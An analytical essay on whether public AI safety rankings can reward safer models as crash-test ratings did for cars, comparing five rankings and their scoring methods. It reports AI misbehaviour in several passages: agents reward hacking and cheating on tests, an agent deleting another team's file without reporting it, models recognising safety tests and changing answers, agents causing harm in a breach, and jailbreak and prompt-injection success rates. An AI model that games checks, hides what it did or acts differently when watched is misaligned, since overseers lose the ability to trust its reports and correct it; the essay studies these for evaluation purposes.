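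Finally, ratings work best when the buyer bears the risk. People pay more for a car that protects their own family but have less reason to pay for one that protects strangers. In Euro NCAP's first tests, no car scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, not even the two that got three stars for protecting occupants.

More accurate ratings can even make people in other cars less safe. Heavy cars protect their occupants, but Duong and Scott cite estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other car in a crash by up to 47%. They calculate that if ratings accounted for weight, buyers would choose a car about seven pounds heavier for every 100-pound increase in the weight of the average car. The extra weight could cause additional deaths valued at up to $215 million, mostly among people in older and lighter cars.

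## Whether published safety rankings can do the same for AI models

By December 2026, at least five organisations were publishing safety rankings of AI models or their developers. These organisations can rate any model the public can use, so a developer can no longer avoid comparison by publishing nothing. The rankings can make safety profitable, as crash-test ratings helped to do for cars, only if they also measure real danger and influence what people buy.

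### Five rankings compared

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, began building performance benchmarks in 2018 and later turned to safety, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024). Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on their responses to requests in a fixed list of hazard categories. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that these requests are single artificial prompts rather than sustained conversations.

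The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, collects evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade nine companies in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. In July 2026, Anthropic came first and Mistral last.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimated cost was above $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $58 for Grok 4.5.

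Two companies launched safety rankings on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan, which tests AI models' security, opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. Some measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and others how agents behave. One counts reward hacking, which METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task instead of solving the problem. The other ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

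| Ranking | Who runs it | What it scores | Are the test items private? | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Consortium of companies and academics | Chatbots' responses to hazardous requests | The official prompts are | MLCommons picks from publicly available systems |
| AI Safety Index | Non-profit | Companies' policies, disclosures and test results | It has no test items of its own | It can skip the survey but still gets a grade |
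| AI Security Leaderboard | Non-profit | Cost of defeating a model's safeguards | Partly | Not if the public can use the model |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Company that also sells private evaluations | Safeguards and agents' behaviour | Yes | Not if the public can use the model |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Company known for capability rankings | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Four of the five tests come from public ones | Not if the public can use the model |

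No group like the car insurers pays for any of these. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to developers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a public contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model leads the reward-hacking ranking.

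These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and one case suggests that Gray Swan is willing to publish results that embarrass a partner. It is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 94.3% of its prompt-injection tests against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Still, a ranking that depends on sales to the companies it ranks could change if those sales became more important.

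### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index with five component tests:

- FORTRESS-AA comes from a test by the data company Scale AI of requests that threaten national security or public safety.
- CyberSecEval-AA comes from a set of hacking tests by Meta.
- Iris Safety-AA comes from another public safety test.
- OR-Bench-AA comes from a test of over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.
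- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the only one Artificial Analysis built itself, checks whether refusals hold when someone tries to get around them.

Artificial Analysis combines two rates. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and H the share of harmless requests that it answers. The score is an average that gives more weight to R. In its simplest form, that is

score = w · R + (1 − w) · H,

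with w above one half. With an invented weight of two thirds, four imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Overcautious | 98% | 50% | 82 |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90 |

A model that refuses everything would come first if the index counted only refusals, although nobody could use it, and a model that answers everything, including harmful requests, would come first if the index counted only answers to harmless requests. Even with the combined score, the model that refuses everything gets 67, while a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones gets 63. A harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls to zero when either rate is zero, would avoid this.

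The weight given to refusals also affects how useful models rank. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a second scores 88% on both. The first model ranks higher, by 88.7 to 88, if refusals get two thirds of the weight, but lower, by 84 to 88, if the two scores are weighted equally. A company whose chemists ask legitimate questions might prefer equal weights, while people who could be victims of a chemical attack would want more weight on refusals.

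Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, including any filters. It runs open-weight models itself without added filters, because a malicious user could run them that way. A business that adds its own filters to an open-weight model may therefore have a safer system than the one tested.

At launch, the index covers hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add some of these later.

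The index also doesn't measure models' tendency to pursue a goal persistently and cause harmful side effects, though Artificial Analysis's launch article cites recent incidents of this as a reason for creating it. A refusal test measures how a model responds when a person asks for something harmful. In the Hugging Face breach, agents did harm while working on a task their own developer had given them. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test is closer to that problem.

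Artificial Analysis developed the risk categories with Nvidia and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work. They include security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, data suppliers such as Scale and Mercor, and model developers such as AI21, NAVER and Reflection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI aren't on the list. The partners helped identify the most concerning harms, so some companies that sell models had a say in what a safety ranking should cover.

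### What Artificial Analysis gains

Artificial Analysis became known for comparing models' intelligence, speed and price. Safety scores give its existing visitors another reason to return. The launch page plots these scores against intelligence, so buyers can see a safety result while choosing a model, much as diners saw hygiene scores on Yelp.

It may also need a new way to tell models apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the best models was shrinking and that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness. When several models score nearly the same on intelligence, a ranking of another quality becomes more valuable to readers.

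Artificial Analysis (2026) had used the same approach in September, when it launched a Cyber Index with Nvidia, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI. That index measures how well agents find and fix software flaws. Companies want to buy that work, so the index is closer to a capability benchmark than to a safety evaluation. The Safety Index may also bring in business from companies that want advice or custom tests. Artificial Analysis hasn't said how much revenue it expects, if any, so its commercial motive is an inference.

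### Whose safety the buyer pays for

Crash-test ratings work best when the buyer is the person at risk. This is nearly true of reward hacking, because a company that uses an agent that does it suffers the damage itself. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

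A model with a better safety score can save a customer enough money to affect which model it buys. Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Suppose the rates in ordinary work are a hundredth of those in the tests, a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, and each case of reward hacking costs it $500. Astra would then cause 7.2 fewer cases a month than Gemini, saving the company $3,600.

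Buyers have no similar reason to choose a model for its protection against biological misuse. A bank that chooses a model with strong biology safeguards gains almost nothing from them, because its employees weren't going to make a pathogen. The bank's choice also doesn't stop an attacker from using another model.

A safer car protects the people in it, so if nine in ten drivers switch to cars that halve their risk of death, deaths fall by 45%. An attacker, however, can still use the weakest AI model available even if nine in ten businesses switch to models with strong safeguards. FAR.AI makes this argument about its own results, in which defeating the strongest safeguards cost more than 200 times as much as defeating Grok 4.5's.

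The rankings can still help if lost sales push the weakest developer to improve. FAR.AI says that other companies already use defences against every weakness it found, so improvement needn't be very expensive. A developer could also withdraw a badly rated model, as Rover withdrew its car. Withdrawal works only for models that run on the developer's own computers, since people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

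Governments are more promising customers for protection against catastrophe, because they are responsible for the strangers who might get hurt. FAR.AI proposes that governments make its Minimal Standard, a list of attacks every leading model should withstand, a condition for public contracts. A developer could then lose revenue because of a danger that private customers ignore. The rule wouldn't directly affect developers that don't want government business.

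### Whether a good score means less harm

Unlike a crash-test dummy, an AI model can recognise a test and behave differently. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. In December, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. This probably matters most for tests of an agent's behaviour. A separate filter that checks requests for dangerous chemistry may work the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

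Gray Swan's main misuse score is the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in a single attempt. For chemical misuse, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. The fourfold difference between the models would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer might suspend the attacker's account, so the true figures could be quite different. FAR.AI's dollar estimates account for repeated attempts more directly.

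MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses, but a good grade shows only that the testers didn't find a critical one. FAR.AI also describes its results as a floor, not proof of security.

For cars, researchers could compare ratings with road deaths. No equivalent study exists for AI yet. Developers could do one for reward hacking by checking whether models with better scores lead to fewer customer reports of agents exceeding their instructions. Biological attacks are fortunately too rare to study this way, so the rankings' accuracy will remain uncertain for the most serious risks.

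### Changing scores and conflicting rankings

A car's structure stays the same after the test, but a developer can change a hosted model or its filters at any time. A safety score therefore needs a date and an exact version. A developer's newer models can also differ greatly from its older ones. Faisal reports reward-hacking rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, so a buyer who relied on Google's overall reputation could badly misjudge either.

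A model's score can also change when the model itself hasn't. In one update of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a monthly ranking by the security company F5, the largest drop among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models was from 91.03 to 73.31. Two others lost about 11 and 15 points. The weights of a released open model don't change by themselves, so the tests probably became harder. Regular updates keep a ranking useful, but a customer who chose one of these models a month earlier may feel misled.

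Small differences in rank often mean little. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That is precise enough to distinguish it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not from several models near the top. Expert grades have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* ranked xAI fourth with 1.17 points out of 4 and Meta sixth with 1.10. One of the seven experts on the panel could have erased that gap by raising Meta's grade by half a point.

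The rankings can also differ because they measure different things, such as a company's policies, a model's safeguards or an agent's honesty. Google DeepMind came third of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's tests that month. In Gray Swan's tests, the Gemini 4 models trail the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on reward hacking, while Google's newest models are among the strongest against prompt injection. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), a study using a commercial testing tool, also found that safety scores varied by subject as well as by model.

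Because safety rankings disagree, developers can choose which result to advertise. Suppose five developers are equally safe and luck alone determines who comes first in each of five unrelated rankings. Each developer has a 67% chance of coming first in at least one, so customers would learn very little from an honest claim to be "ranked first for safety."

### Whether developers and buyers respond

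The two rankings from December are too recent to judge by their effect on sales. The older ones have had more time, but there is little clear evidence that developers advertise them. In its September announcement, OpenAI compared Astra's alignment with that of competitors' models using a test it had built itself, although AILuminate and the Future of Life Institute's index already existed.

Developers may get publicity more easily from other people. Gray Swan supplies charts, data, logos and a suggested citation for anyone who wants to report its results. Within a week of the launch, TechRadar had credited OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in a headline (Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Such coverage gives developers some of the benefit of an advertisement for free.

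Developers show some signs of caring about outside tests. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, people often got past the safeguards of Chinese open models within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models usually took many hours. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Developers also sponsor the prizes, so they evidently find the contests useful. But they would want stronger safeguards even without a public ranking, if only to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

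Some of the practices that the Future of Life Institute grades have improved. In 2025, the institute credited OpenAI with answering its survey comprehensively and being the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. In 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and several companies published fuller safety frameworks. The institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, which could explain the frameworks even if the grades had no effect.

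The institute lists steps that each company could take with modest effort to improve its next grade. It could test its influence more directly by checking whether companies take these steps much more often than similar steps it didn't list. If they do, the index is probably affecting them. Choosing at random which recommendations to publish would improve the test, but the institute would have to withhold some good advice.

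Evidence about buyers is weaker still. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, argues that most organisations lack the expertise to test models for their own needs and fall back on standard benchmarks. Its examples, MMLU and GPQA, both measure capability. This suggests there is room for a simple safety score, but Credo AI has an interest in saying that customers need help.

In early September, the model recommendation tool on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* weighed intelligence, speed and cost. If customers want safety, Artificial Analysis has a strong reason to add it.

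Researchers could use F5's ranking to measure the effect on purchases. When an open model's score falls because the test has changed, the model itself is as safe as before. Researchers could check whether its use falls compared with that of similar models whose scores stayed the same. Duong and Scott used this approach for cars that lost an award when the criteria changed. OpenRouter's usage data might be enough for a first attempt, although it wouldn't cover companies that run models on their own computers.

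### Whether the incidents of 2026 created a market

The number of businesses now working on safety tests is the best evidence that this year's incidents raised demand. Artificial Analysis cited recent incidents in its launch article and attracted 26 partners. AISI found that all five models it evaluated had cheated, and in July the Cloud Security Alliance, a corporate computer security body, published *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), a note on what that finding meant for trust. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress also demanded action after the Hugging Face breach.

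Companies are also giving agents more access to their files and systems, so an agent that cheats or follows instructions on a malicious web page can do them more damage. This would raise demand for reliability and security even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Demand could rise further if insurers began using the scores to offer lower premiums.

But a long list of partners shows interest from sellers more than from buyers. Security companies gain when customers worry about AI, and joining a launch requires little of them. Stanford HAI found that capability no longer clearly separates the leading models, which could also explain why companies are looking for something else to compete on. The incidents happened at about the same time as the gap narrowed, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

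This market could also grow without fixing the original shortage. A company may pay to learn whether an agent leaks its passwords but not whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. A bundled score might help, because customers who choose a model for its overall safety score may reward its biology safeguards without caring about them. But customers who can see the separate results will probably look at the ones that affect their own business.

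### What is easy to score

Developers will probably improve what a ranking measures and neglect what it leaves out, as Toyota did when it strengthened only the side of the RAV4 that IIHS tested. Refusals are relatively easy to score because a grader can usually tell whether a model answered a request. It is much harder to score whether a model manipulates a lonely user over several months, or whether a developer would notice its agents working against it.

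Artificial Analysis starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes its score harder to dispute but draws attention away from contested harms. Four of its tests are based on public ones, which makes them easier for developers to prepare for. Public tests can also stop being useful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, some harmless but dangerous-sounding and others unsafe, and the lab now marks it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

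Testers can make a narrow ranking harder to exploit. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. A developer that prepares only for the published attacks would risk a worse score next time. Rankings can also grow to cover more subjects, as crash tests did. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes work on tests of agents and of attacks that use images. Someone has to pay for this expansion, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the newest models because the work requires more technical skill.

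The Future of Life Institute grades what automated tests miss, including each company's plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. No company scored above C− in that area. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger limits. Anthropic still ranked first, because a company can lower its standards and keep its place if its competitors do the same or were already worse. A fixed standard, such as the one FAR.AI proposes for public contracts, would fail every developer that fell below it, even if all of them did.
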